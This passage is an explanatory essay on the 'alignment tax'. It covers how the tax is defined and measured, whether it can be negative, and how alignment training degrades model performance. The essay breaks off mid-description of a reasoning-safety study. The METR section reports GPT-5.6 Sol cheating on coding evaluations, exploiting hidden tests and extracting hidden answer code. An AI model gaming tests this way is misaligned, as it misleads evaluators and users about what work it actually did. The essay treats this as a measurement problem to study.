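# The alignment tax: what it is, whether it can be negative, and whether alignment research can be separated from capabilities research

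## What an alignment tax is and why developers care about it

An alignment tax, sometimes called a "safety tax", is the extra resources used and performance lost in making an AI system aligned, compared with building a similar system without that effort. A system is aligned to the degree that it tries to do what its developers or users intend. According to the entry on the term at LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of writing on AI alignment, the tax includes developers' time, computation and lost performance as well as money.

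Developers care about the tax because it affects whether they will align their systems. If the aligned version costs much more or performs worse, a company has a reason to sell the unaligned one.

### A model before and after alignment training

In January 2022 the AI company OpenAI replaced GPT-3 as the default language model for its paying customers. The new models, which OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced as InstructGPT, were versions of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions.

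OpenAI published a sample in which GPT-3 and InstructGPT were given the same request, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same form, beginning with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." InstructGPT produced a short account of people who went to the Moon and took pictures. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained that GPT-3 predicts how the text would continue if it appeared on a random web page. On a web page, such a request could easily be one item in a list of exercises.

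GPT-3 behaves as it does because of how OpenAI made it. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes as a document generator. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions.

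A central method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which all the leading laboratories use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). To make InstructGPT, OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that people had written to requests from OpenAI's customers. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the language model so that its answers scored highly with the reward model. RLHF lets developers train a model to be helpful without formally defining "helpful", because people only have to recognise which answer is more helpful.

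Capability is what a system can do when somebody directs it at a task, and it is separate from alignment. GPT-3 was almost certainly trained on plenty of text about the Moon landing, and OpenAI's customers could get it to do many tasks with carefully written prompts, but it lacked the tendency to treat a request as an instruction to follow. Researchers measure capability mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items, such as exam questions or passages to translate, with a rule for scoring them.

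InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some of these academic language benchmarks because it had been trained only on customers' tasks. OpenAI called this loss an alignment tax. Customers who switched from GPT-3 to InstructGPT got a model that could explain the Moon landing to a child but was slightly less accurate on some academic tasks.

Researchers define "aligned" in different ways. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which described InstructGPT, aimed for a model that acts as its user intends. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, defines an aligned system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. A harmless model refuses to help build a bomb, even when its user wants that help. Under this broader definition, the alignment tax also includes the harmless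 requests that a model refuses by mistake.

### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than the term. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) that aligning an advanced AI takes extra code and testing, and rules out some of the fastest ways of doing things. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a single system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as a person.) In the full text, on the Alignment Forum, he compares two projects with the same ideas about capabilities and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can, but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every shortcut and ends with an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.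 If the hasty project takes three years, the careful one would normally take at least four and a half; if the hasty one takes ten, the careful one would take at least twelve.

Yudkowsky supports this partly by analogy. Engineers check a space probe unusually thoroughly because nobody can correct it after launch. NASA has written almost entirely bug-free software for some projects, at a hundred times the cost per line. Yudkowsky then lists what would add time to an AI project: new components for monitoring, longer tests, slower approval of changes, and quick solutions that a careful team has to turn down. These arguments make it plausible that strong demands for safety slow a project down, but they don't establish the 50% figure, and Yudkowsky had no pair of AI projects to compare.

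The term came two years later. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces it to a talk that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. He was thinking of a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent, and the tax was "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The emphasis had moved from time in Yudkowsky's version to competence in Christiano's.

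Papers still differ on what counts as an alignment tax. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) uses "alignment tax" to mean only lost performance, which it measures with benchmark scores. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses "safety tax" to mean both the complexity of implementing a technique and the damage to general capabilities. A claim that a method has "no alignment tax" therefore means little unless readers know what the method's inventors counted as a tax.

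The LessWrong entry describes two extremes. With no tax, aligning a system sacrifices no performance, so a developer may as well do it. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its performance, so the developer must choose between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. GreaterWrong's *what is an alignment tax* extends the maximum to include an aligned system that would take forever to develop, require infinite computation or be completely useless. According to the LessWrong entry, real cases probably fall somewhere between the extremes.

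Even if there is no alignment tax, people who want the unaligned behaviour itself still have a motive to deploy an unaligned system. Somebody who wants help with a fraud, for example, is worse off with a model that refuses, however good it is at everything else.

For the cases in between, Christiano distinguished two responses. The first is to pay the tax, which means that companies and governments accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. The EA Forum entry on the subject adds that this could happen through persuading individual actors, or through coordination that lets a whole group pay together. The second is to reduce the tax. Researchers can advance the kinds of algorithm that are easiest to align, or find ways to align the algorithms developers already use. They succeed when the tax is low enough that developers would willingly pay it. Each response makes the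 other easier, since a lower tax takes less willpower to pay.

### Three kinds of tax and three kinds of competitiveness

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike divides the alignment tax into three types according to what the developer gives up.

A performance tax is a loss of ability at some task, measured by comparing the aligned model with the unaligned pretrained model. Alignment training sometimes raises a score, in which case the tax is negative. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computation, and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to get from a pretrained model to one that is aligned enough to release.

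Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) had earlier drawn a similar division in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, though his purpose was to discuss whether unaligned AIs would outcompete aligned ones. In his terms, a system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals or better, cost-competitive if it is not much more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if its makers can finish it sooner than its rivals or not much later.

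Leike's development tax roughly corresponds to Kokotajlo's cost category, and his time-to-deployment tax to Kokotajlo's date category. Running costs fit less neatly, because Kokotajlo counts them under cost, together with the cost of building, while Leike treats them as a way to express the performance tax, since a developer can often recover lost performance by using more computation on each answer. Leike also compares an aligned model with its own unaligned starting point, whereas Kokotajlo compares it with whatever competitors have. A laboratory with a long lead could therefore stay competitive despite a large tax, while one far behind could lose even with no tax.

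Kokotajlo's version is more useful for asking which part of the tax would matter most. He sketches three futures, which he does not claim are the most likely. In the first, a single AI system improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A project whose system is twice as capable at half the price will still lose if it finishes 100 days late. In the second, AI agents gradually take over the world economy across several decades. Delay is mostly irrelevant, and the designs with the best combination of price and performance win. In the third, powerful factions scheme against each other for almost a decade with the help of AI advisers, so the quality of the advice matters far more than its price. An alignment method that is slow to develop but sacrifices little performance would suit the second future and could be ruinous in the first.

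### Why a tax discourages adoption

Leike's argument in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* is about commercial competition. Suppose several companies have pretrained models of roughly equal ability, and one company aligns its model more thoroughly than the others, which makes it somewhat worse at writing code. Customers who mainly want code now get better results from a competitor's less aligned model, and they can switch easily because they use the models over the internet. The careful company loses market share, and its alignment technique spreads less than it otherwise would have. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market, though he offers no sales figures to support this judgement.

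A company without rivals would also have reasons to skimp on alignment. If alignment makes the model weaker, the model is worth less to customers. A large bill for alignment makes the investment harder to justify. And if customers would have paid for the unaligned model, the company loses revenue for every day it spends on alignment.

Leike's real-market example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with conservative safeguards, which made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and became more widely used. Leike counts the safeguards as a performance tax but notes that this is "only correlation", since the products differed in several other ways. The example therefore shows how a tax could drive customers away, but it is weak evidence that one did. It also concerns harmlessness, since OpenAI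 was restricting what people could make with the model, rather than getting the model to do what they asked.

The commercial argument works only if the tax falls on something customers want, and InstructGPT's apparently did not. Kahn (2022) reported in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* that OpenAI's reviewers and trial customers much preferred its responses to GPT-3's, although it did slightly worse on some academic benchmarks. He suggested that such benchmarks may be a poor guide to what businesses want from language software. Leike agrees that customers prefer the instruction-following models, but points out that the preference figures leave out content restrictions, which may carry a tax of their own. Customer demand therefore gives developers a reason to train models to follow instructions, but may not give them one to train models to refuse some of those instructions.

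Two conditions would weaken the pressure, and one is regulation or something like it. Leike says companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford significant taxes if nobody enforces alignment standards on all of them. If every seller has to meet the same standard, they all bear the tax, so a customer cannot escape it by switching.

The other condition is that the system does not compete for customers. Leike has in mind AI systems that do alignment research for their own developer. If the computation for this work came to 1% of the cost of developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise it to 11%, which the developer could probably afford as long as the tax does not compound from one generation of models to the next. Delay would still be a problem, because developers would have to slow down or pause if alignment research fell behind capabilities, and Leike expects that to be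 very difficult to coordinate.

### The cost of one system and the effects of research

Measuring an alignment tax means comparing two versions of a system while holding everything else fixed. Yudkowsky made this explicit by assuming that both of his projects had the same ideas about capabilities. The size of the tax does not show whether research meant for alignment adds to those ideas.

There are reasons to suspect that alignment research does add to capabilities. InstructGPT came out of OpenAI's alignment research, and customers liked it because it was more useful. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, when they also do most of their alignment training. Even Christiano's second response, reducing the tax, includes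 advancing the algorithms that are easiest to align, which means deliberately making some AI systems more capable.

If a method aligns a model and also improves its performance at no extra cost, the tax is negative, and every developer has a commercial reason to use the method. But the method may also help developers build more capable systems sooner, including systems that no existing method can align. A developer who cares only about performance may be able to use the part that improves the model and leave out the part that aligns it. By contrast, a rule that a person must approve everything an AI system does would be a heavy tax on that system but would not help anyone build a stronger one.

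## The baseline, the score and whether the tax can be negative

Whether a method has a negative alignment tax depends on the unaligned system used as the baseline, the test given to both systems, and how the test is scored. Developers make these choices differently, and a different choice can turn a loss into a gain even if the aligned model doesn't change.

### Two ways to put a number on lost performance

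The simplest way is to subtract one score from another. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, take the pretrained model's score on a set of general tests and subtract the score of the same model after safety training:

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

A model whose score drops from 60 to 55 has a tax of 5 points, and one whose score rises from 60 to 63 has a tax of −3 points.

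In one experiment, Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, to imitate the answers in a 10,000-example safety dataset. These are its scores on the six tests they use for general capability, with the tax calculated from the formula.

| Test | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.90 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22.90 | 24.58 | −1.68 |
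| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 71.07 | 70.00 | 1.07 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 67.28 | 57.12 | 10.16 |
| HHH (choosing helpful, honest and harmless answers) | 86.61 | 87.89 | −1.28 |
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading wording) | 46.30 | 41.92 | 4.38 |

The training lowered the model's score for following precise instructions by 10 points and slightly raised its score on GPQA, a set of science questions. The GPQA gain probably doesn't reflect an improvement in science ability. Each question has four options, and the model did no better than random guessing, which gets about 25% right, before or after the training.

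Averaging the point changes on the six tests gives a tax of 2.3 points. Averaging the percentage changes, which is equally reasonable, gives a loss of about 13%, mostly because the very low score on SimpleQA fell by 62%. Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 20% for the same model, because their summary figure also includes four safety tests, and the score on one of those more than tripled. They treat the individual scores as their main evidence, which is sensible, since the summary figure combines the tax with the safety gains.

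A company can't easily tell how much a loss of 2.3 points would cost it. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike therefore converts lost performance into computation. If the aligned model needs T% more computation per answer to match the baseline's score, the tax is T%.

One way to use the extra computation is best-of-n, in which the model attempts a task n times and a person or a program keeps the best attempt. Leike gives the example of a model that always needs best-of-2. It uses twice as much computation as a model that answers once, so the tax is 100%.

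Leike also considers a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks. He multiplies 4 by 10% to get a tax of 40%, but this seems to be a slip. Out of 100 tasks, the model answers 90 once and 10 four times, for a total of 130 attempts. The baseline makes 100, so the tax is 30%. A tax of 40% would be right if the model tried each hard task once, failed, and then made four more attempts, for a total of 140. By the same method, best-of-2 on every task would be a 200% tax, but Leike puts it at 100%. A model that makes n attempts on a share p of its tasks, and one attempt on the rest, has a tax of p × (n − 1).

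The same loss can look quite different when measured in points than when measured in computation. In an invented example, a baseline solves 75% of tasks and an aligned model solves 50%. If every attempt succeeds or fails independently, two attempts by the aligned model both fail 25% of the time, so best-of-2 brings it back to 75%. The tax is 25 points, or 100% more computation. If the baseline instead solves 99% and the aligned model 90%, two attempts both fail 1% of the time, so best-of-2 again matches the baseline. The tax is still 100% more computation, although the model lost only 9 points.

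Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that gets a problem wrong once will often get it wrong again. Somebody also has to recognise the best attempt, which is easy for code that comes with tests and hard for legal advice. If the aligned model refuses a request every time, repeating the request won't recover the score.

Measuring the tax in computation shows why developers might tolerate a very large tax on a few tasks. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, specialised agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry a catastrophic risk. An agent that uses ten times as much computation and handles 1% of tasks adds 9% to the total. The developer must still identify the dangerous tasks, and that check adds some computation to every task.

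The same conversion works when the tax is negative. On average, people who compared answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers significantly preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. GPT-3 needs roughly a hundred times as much computation for each word. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* concludes that most customers would probably prefer InstructGPT to a base model of similar size even if OpenAI spent a lot of extra computation on the base model's answers.

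### Which unaligned model to compare with

InstructGPT looks so good here partly because its competitor is a base model. Suppose a company tests three versions of one language model. The base model, which has only learned to predict text, scores 50. A helpful-only model, which the company has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, scores 72. The aligned model, which follows instructions and refuses the harmful ones, scores 70. (These numbers are invented too.)

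The tax is 50 − 70 = −20 against the base model and 72 − 70 = +2 against the helpful-only model. Both figures are correct. Learning to follow instructions added 22 points, and learning to refuse then removed 2.

The right baseline depends on what the company is deciding. If it wants to know whether post-training as a whole damages the abilities the model learned from text, it should compare with the base model. But nobody who sells a chatbot would seriously consider selling the base model instead. The tempting alternative is the helpful-only model, and compared with that model the tax is small. The result also depends on what "aligned" means. If it means trying to do what the user intends, the 22 points come from alignment. If it means refusing to do harm, alignment accounts only for the 2 points lost.

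Papers don't always use the baseline they define. Sun and colleagues' formula starts from a pretrained model, but their experiments start from "Instruct" models, which Meta and Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. The table above therefore shows what extra safety training does to a model that was already an assistant, but not whether alignment as a whole made Llama better or worse.

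Some testers use a different baseline, an aligned model with its refusals removed. A developer can make one by training the finished model a little further on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which takes much less training than repeating all of post-training without the safety part. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, seems to have had such a model when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it access to the final model and to a "railfree" version. METR doesn't explain the word, but presumably OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards or never added them.

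A model whose refusals have been removed can score differently from one that was never trained to refuse. If removal raises the invented model's score from 70 to 71, the tax is 1 point instead of 2, because removal has undone only half of the damage. If the removal is clumsy and lowers the score to 68, the tax is −2, and the refusals appear to have made the model more capable. A negative tax against this baseline may therefore only reflect damage done by the removal.

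### What counts as success

Even with the baseline settled, the result can depend on the scoring rule, and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes 50% of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

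METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR counts an attempt to raise the score as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

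The model's time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR also tried discarding the attempts in which the model cheated. This gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it believes the model is not significantly ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks, which is a reason to doubt the 270-hour figure.

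METR scored one model in different ways, so it did not measure a tax. But suppose OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol to stop cheating, and the model then failed every task on which it used to cheat. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the time horizon would stay at 11.3 hours and the tax would be zero. If cheating counted as success, the horizon would fall from over 270 hours to 11.3, and the tax would look very large. If the retrained model solved some of those tasks honestly, the tax would be negative under METR's usual rule but might still be very large if cheating counted as success.

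METR's usual rule is better for measuring the alignment tax. A customer who asks for working software gets nothing from a program that passes its tests by looking up the answers. Cheating is also an alignment failure, because the model is not doing what the person who set the task intended. If a scoring rule rewards cheating, almost any alignment method that works will therefore lower the score and appear to impose a tax.

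Refusals raise a similar problem. The safety training in the table also raised Llama's score on StrongREJECT, a test of how well a model withholds help with harmful requests, from 56.59 to 97.27. Sun and colleagues count this as an improvement in safety, but someone who wanted the harmful help would call it a loss of ability. The model would also score lower on a benchmark that measured how well it completed harmful tasks.

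*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) discusses the old thought experiment of an AI that kills everybody so that it can fill the universe with paperclips over billions of years. No company today would pay for an AI that can plan that far ahead, so preventing an AI from doing so has practically no tax. This seems right, but customers do want systems that can plan over weeks and months, so the tax is negligible only if developers can limit very long-term planning without making the AI worse at the planning customers want.

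### Can the tax fall below zero?

According to the LessWrong entry on the alignment tax, the best case is no tax at all. In *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, described a better case, in which the properties that make a system aligned also make it more capable.

AE Studio assumes that companies will keep building more powerful AI because the financial incentives are so strong. It argues that a company loses nothing by using an alignment method with no tax, but gains nothing either. If the method also makes the system more capable, even a company that doesn't care about safety has to use it or fall behind. The best method AE Studio can imagine would eliminate the risk that AI destroys humanity and improve capabilities so much that nobody could compete without it. AE Studio calls the idea "fairly speculative and optimistic".

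*The case for a negative alignment tax* claims that a good enough method shifts the whole trade-off between safety and performance, so that the developer chooses among systems that are all safer and more capable than the ones it could build before. The developer may still have to give up some performance for a little more safety when choosing among these systems.

Among other evidence, AE Studio points out that GPT-4 is far more useful and aligned than its base model. The same comparison gave −20 in the invented example. OpenAI trained GPT-4 both to answer requests and to decline dangerous ones, and the added usefulness may come entirely from the training to answer. A commenter on the post added that a base model may have abilities it seldom shows. For example, a base model might occasionally write professional code, when the prompt happens to elicit it, while the trained model reliably writes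 like a beginner. The trained model would get the better average score, even though training had destroyed a valuable ability.

Another commenter objected that the tax can never be negative. Let B be the best score a developer could reach with a given budget by any method. Let A be the best score it could reach with that budget using only methods that produce an aligned system. Any method allowed for A is also allowed for B, so B is at least as high as A, and the tax, B − A, is at least zero.

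Suppose somebody discovers an alignment method that brings the invented model's score to 75, while the helpful-only model still scores 72. A developer who cared only about performance could use the new method too, so the best available score is 75 with or without a requirement to be aligned, and the tax is zero. The tax is −3 only if the baseline is the helpful-only model that the developer would otherwise have built.

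The objection is logically sound, but negative taxes can still matter. Developers choose from the methods they know, and they haven't tried most of them. People looking for safety may find an improvement that people looking for performance had missed, and the aligned system will then outperform its competitors for a while. Once the method is public, competitors will copy the useful part, and the effect on safety will depend on whether they can do so without copying the alignment.

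The commenter thought they usually could, and gave his own example. A developer can program an AI agent to think through the consequences of an action before taking it, which may well make the agent more effective. But the agent takes slightly longer if it checks whether the action is ethical as well as whether it will work. A developer who leaves out the ethical check therefore gets the benefit and avoids a small tax.

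AE Studio replied that there are two kinds of technique. Some, like the agent that thinks ahead, can serve either alignment or capabilities, depending on how a developer implements them. Others improve both, because the gain in capability is part of how they work. *The case for a negative alignment tax* gives RLHF as probably the best example of the second kind, because all the major laboratories use it, including some that "seem to hardly care about alignment per se".

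A simple test of this claim is to remove the part of the technique that produces the alignment and see whether the capability goes too. RLHF fails this test if alignment includes harmlessness. A company can tell its raters to reward helpful answers and ignore whether they are harmful, which produces a helpful-only model that is still useful but no longer refuses harmful requests. The commenter expected such a model to be, if anything, more capable. A company could also use RLHF to make a better spambot, by asking people which messages seem most human and make them most want to buy.

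RLHF is a much better example if alignment means trying to do what the user or developer intends. A model that ignores its instructions is neither aligned in this sense nor very useful, and it's hard to see how a developer could remove the tendency to follow instructions and keep the model useful. The spambot is consistent with this, since it does what its developer wants. AE Studio's reply is therefore right about the alignment that customers already pay for. But it gives little reason to expect the same of the alignment they aren't paying for, which AE Studio's argument about incentives was also supposed to cover.

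AE Studio hopes to go deeper than RLHF and build systems that count other people's interests among their own goals. One commenter argued that an agent pursuing goal A will necessarily achieve less of A if it also has to serve goal B. Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, replied that developers should build the agent so that other people's goals are its own from the start. He suspects that many social skills depend on this.

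The commenter's argument doesn't show much about the tax. An AI that wants paperclips will make fewer of them if it also has to help people, but its customers never wanted the paperclips. Rosenblatt's reply is weakest in its suspicion about social skills. A good confidence trickster can predict how his victims will feel without sharing their goals. If an AI can also learn to predict people without caring about them, developers can give it social skills without aligning it.

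If Rosenblatt were right that no AI could be really capable without caring about other people, the best aligned system would be more capable than any unaligned one. The tax would still be zero against the best system of any sort, because that system would be aligned. But it would be negative against the best unaligned system, and no company would have a commercial reason to build an unaligned one. AE Studio has described what this would look like but has not shown that it is true.

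A commenter also objected that alignment can improve a model and still have a positive tax, if spending the same money on something else would have improved the model more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a laboratory can spend $10 million on an alignment method that raises its model's score by 5 points, or on additional ordinary training that raises it by 8. Choosing alignment leaves the score 3 points lower than it could have been. AE Studio answered that some alignment techniques may turn out to be the cheapest way to improve certain capabilities. That is possible, but a higher score after alignment training wouldn't be enough to show it, because the techniques would have to be compared with the best other use of the money.

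The same commenter also thought that gains from some methods shouldn't cancel losses from others. If 90% of alignment methods brought a net benefit and 10% didn't, he would still say there was a tax. This makes sense if a safe system needs the other 10%. A company would adopt the beneficial methods for its own reasons, but would still have to be persuaded to adopt the rest.

### Why safe AI could stay harder to build

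Another comment on *The case for a negative alignment tax* distinguished three possible meanings of "alignment tax". Two of them concern transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

One definition of the alignment tax is how much harder it is to build the nearest safe AI than the nearest dangerous AI. Another, which also accounts for what developers are likely to do, is the expected difficulty of building transformative AI if it turns out safe, minus the expected difficulty whether or not it turns out safe. The last is the average amount by which effort put into alignment reduces the capability or usefulness of AI in general.

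Alignment effort can produce a gain on average even while safe AI remains harder to build than dangerous AI. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* illustrates this by comparing research to a technology tree in a computer game, where each technology a player unlocks makes the connected ones easier to reach. Some research lies on the way to both safe and dangerous AI. Whether it does good depends on where it sits in the tree and on what other people are unlocking at the same time.

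Suppose dangerous AI needs ten more advances, and safe AI needs the same ten plus four that only make it safe. In a year, alignment researchers make three of the shared advances and one of the safety-only ones. The shared advances improve existing products so much that they bring in more money than the year's research cost, so on average, effort on alignment has more than paid for itself. But dangerous AI is now seven advances away, down from ten, and safe AI is ten away, down from fourteen. The gap between them has shrunk from four advances to three, entirely because of the safety-only advance.

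In the version that takes account of what developers are likely to do, the tax can fall without safe AI becoming any easier to build. Using the example's original numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that developers build the safe AI, which takes 14 advances, and an 80% chance that they build the dangerous one, which takes 10. The expected number of advances is 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.8, so the tax is 14 − 10.8 = 3.2. If developers become more willing to do the extra work, and the chance that they build the safe AI rises to 90%, the expected number rises to 13.6 and the tax falls to 0.4.

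AE Studio accepted that improving capabilities through alignment research doesn't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI, but said its hopes rest on techniques powerful enough to draw developers from dangerous systems to safe ones. Such a technique would have to give developers a quicker way to build safe AI, or make dangerous AI so unattractive that they stop pursuing it, and a technique that only improves today's products does neither.

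The gap may also change as AI becomes more capable. *Safety tax functions* suggests treating the tax as a function of capability instead of a single number. The tax might fall to zero once researchers find a lasting solution to alignment, or it might keep taking the same share of resources forever. Leike expects current methods to fail at some point because people will struggle to judge the work of very capable models well enough to give reliable feedback. If he is right, a company that measures a negative tax on this year's model learns little about the tax on the first model its methods can't align.

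## How alignment training lowers performance

Alignment training can overwrite abilities a model learned earlier, make its answers less varied or its confidence less accurate, disrupt its reasoning, or lead it to refuse harmless requests. Only the refusals result from trying to prevent harm, and only partly. The other losses are side effects of how developers train the model, and most can occur even when they aren't training it to refuse anything.

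### Forgetting

A language model stores all its abilities in the same parameters. When a developer trains it on new examples, each step changes the parameters to improve its score on those examples. These changes can also make the model worse at other tasks, which is called forgetting. If it gets worse at translating French, for example, its score won't drop if the new examples contain no French.

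OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 with human feedback. It hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and used about 13,000 prompts to train GPT-3 to imitate good answers, 33,000 to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the resulting model did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text; and on a French-to-English translation test.

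These losses are unsurprising given the training data, which was over 96% English. In nearly half of the prompts from customers, they asked the model to write something new. In only 2.6%, they asked it to answer a question from a supplied text, the skill that SQuAD and DROP measure.

OpenAI recovered most of the lost performance by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning, as one would expect if the model had been forgetting. It also tried strengthening the penalty for drifting away from GPT-3, but even 100 times the usual penalty did not fully restore the scores of the 1.3-billion-parameter model. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities that those prompts never use.

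The same training produced large gains on other measures. OpenAI's raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 25% of the time, compared with 75% for the InstructGPT version trained without the original text.

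Alignment training made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on the academic reading benchmarks SQuAD and DROP, but better at working from texts that customers supplied. On those customer requests, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Refusing harmful requests did not cause InstructGPT's performance losses. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness during training, and the model usually followed harmful instructions. When researchers told it to be as offensive as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

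### Less accurate confidence and less varied answers

A model can keep the same test score while something else about its answers gets worse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions from exams written for people. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%, with some exam scores rising and others falling. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam abilities come mainly from pretraining.

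Post-training made GPT-4's calibration much worse on a subset of the MMLU exam questions. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. The base model came close to this.

Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 questions right both before and after training, but its average confidence rises from 70% to 90%. A user who double-checks only the answers the model seems unsure about will now miss more of its mistakes.

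Medical scores also fell, even though the exam average was flat. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the base model with the released one on 14 sets of medical questions and found that the base model scored 3–5% higher. The comparison doesn't show whether learning to follow instructions or learning to avoid harm lowered the scores.

Calibration suffers partly because developers rarely reward it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so training for the highest score teaches the model to guess. RLHF can also teach a model to adjust its confidence to agree with the user.

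Studies differ on which stage of training worsens calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that training a model on examples of instructions and answers worsened its calibration significantly, and that RLHF afterwards did little further harm. *SuperHF* (2023) found that RLHF slightly improved the calibration of one base model but worsened that of a model that already followed instructions. Post-training therefore often worsens calibration, but not always.

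Some of the lost information may also be recoverable. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) compared the probabilities that the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 70B assigned to their answers, and found the same pattern as in GPT-4. But it also found that models trained with RLHF can give well-calibrated confidence when asked to state it in words.

What a model writes about its confidence can go wrong in the opposite direction. OpenAI asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed the size, weight and density of the cannonball among the things it might depend on. OpenAI suspects that InstructGPT hedged so much partly because the contractors had instructions to reward humility. (GPT-3's answer was that a pumpkin is a strong magnet, so the hedging was still an improvement.)

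Training can also narrow the range of a model's answers. OpenAI gave its models pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as whether a mechanic said that "he" or "she" had finished a repair, and measured how evenly each model divided its probability between them. GPT-3's division was about as even as splitting every pair 79 to 21. After training to imitate the contractors' answers, the equivalent split was 89 to 11. OpenAI noted that its instruction-trained models seemed to favor one sentence more strongly, whether or not that sentence matched a stereotype.

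Reinforcement learning can narrow the answers further, because it rewards whatever scores highest and usually gives no credit for variety. This narrowing does little harm when a question has one right answer, but it matters more when a customer wants twenty different story ideas, or when a developer uses best-of-n, since extra attempts help only if they differ.

### Disrupted reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how adding safety training after reasoning training affects a model's reasoning ability. They use "safety" to mean refusing harmful requests.

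Their main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an instruction-following Qwen model from Alibaba to reason. Huang and colleagues trained s1.1 to imitate 1,000 examples of refusals, going through the examples five times. They did this separately with two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every example contains the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, which comes from earlier research, each example contains long reasoning about the request, followed by a refusal.

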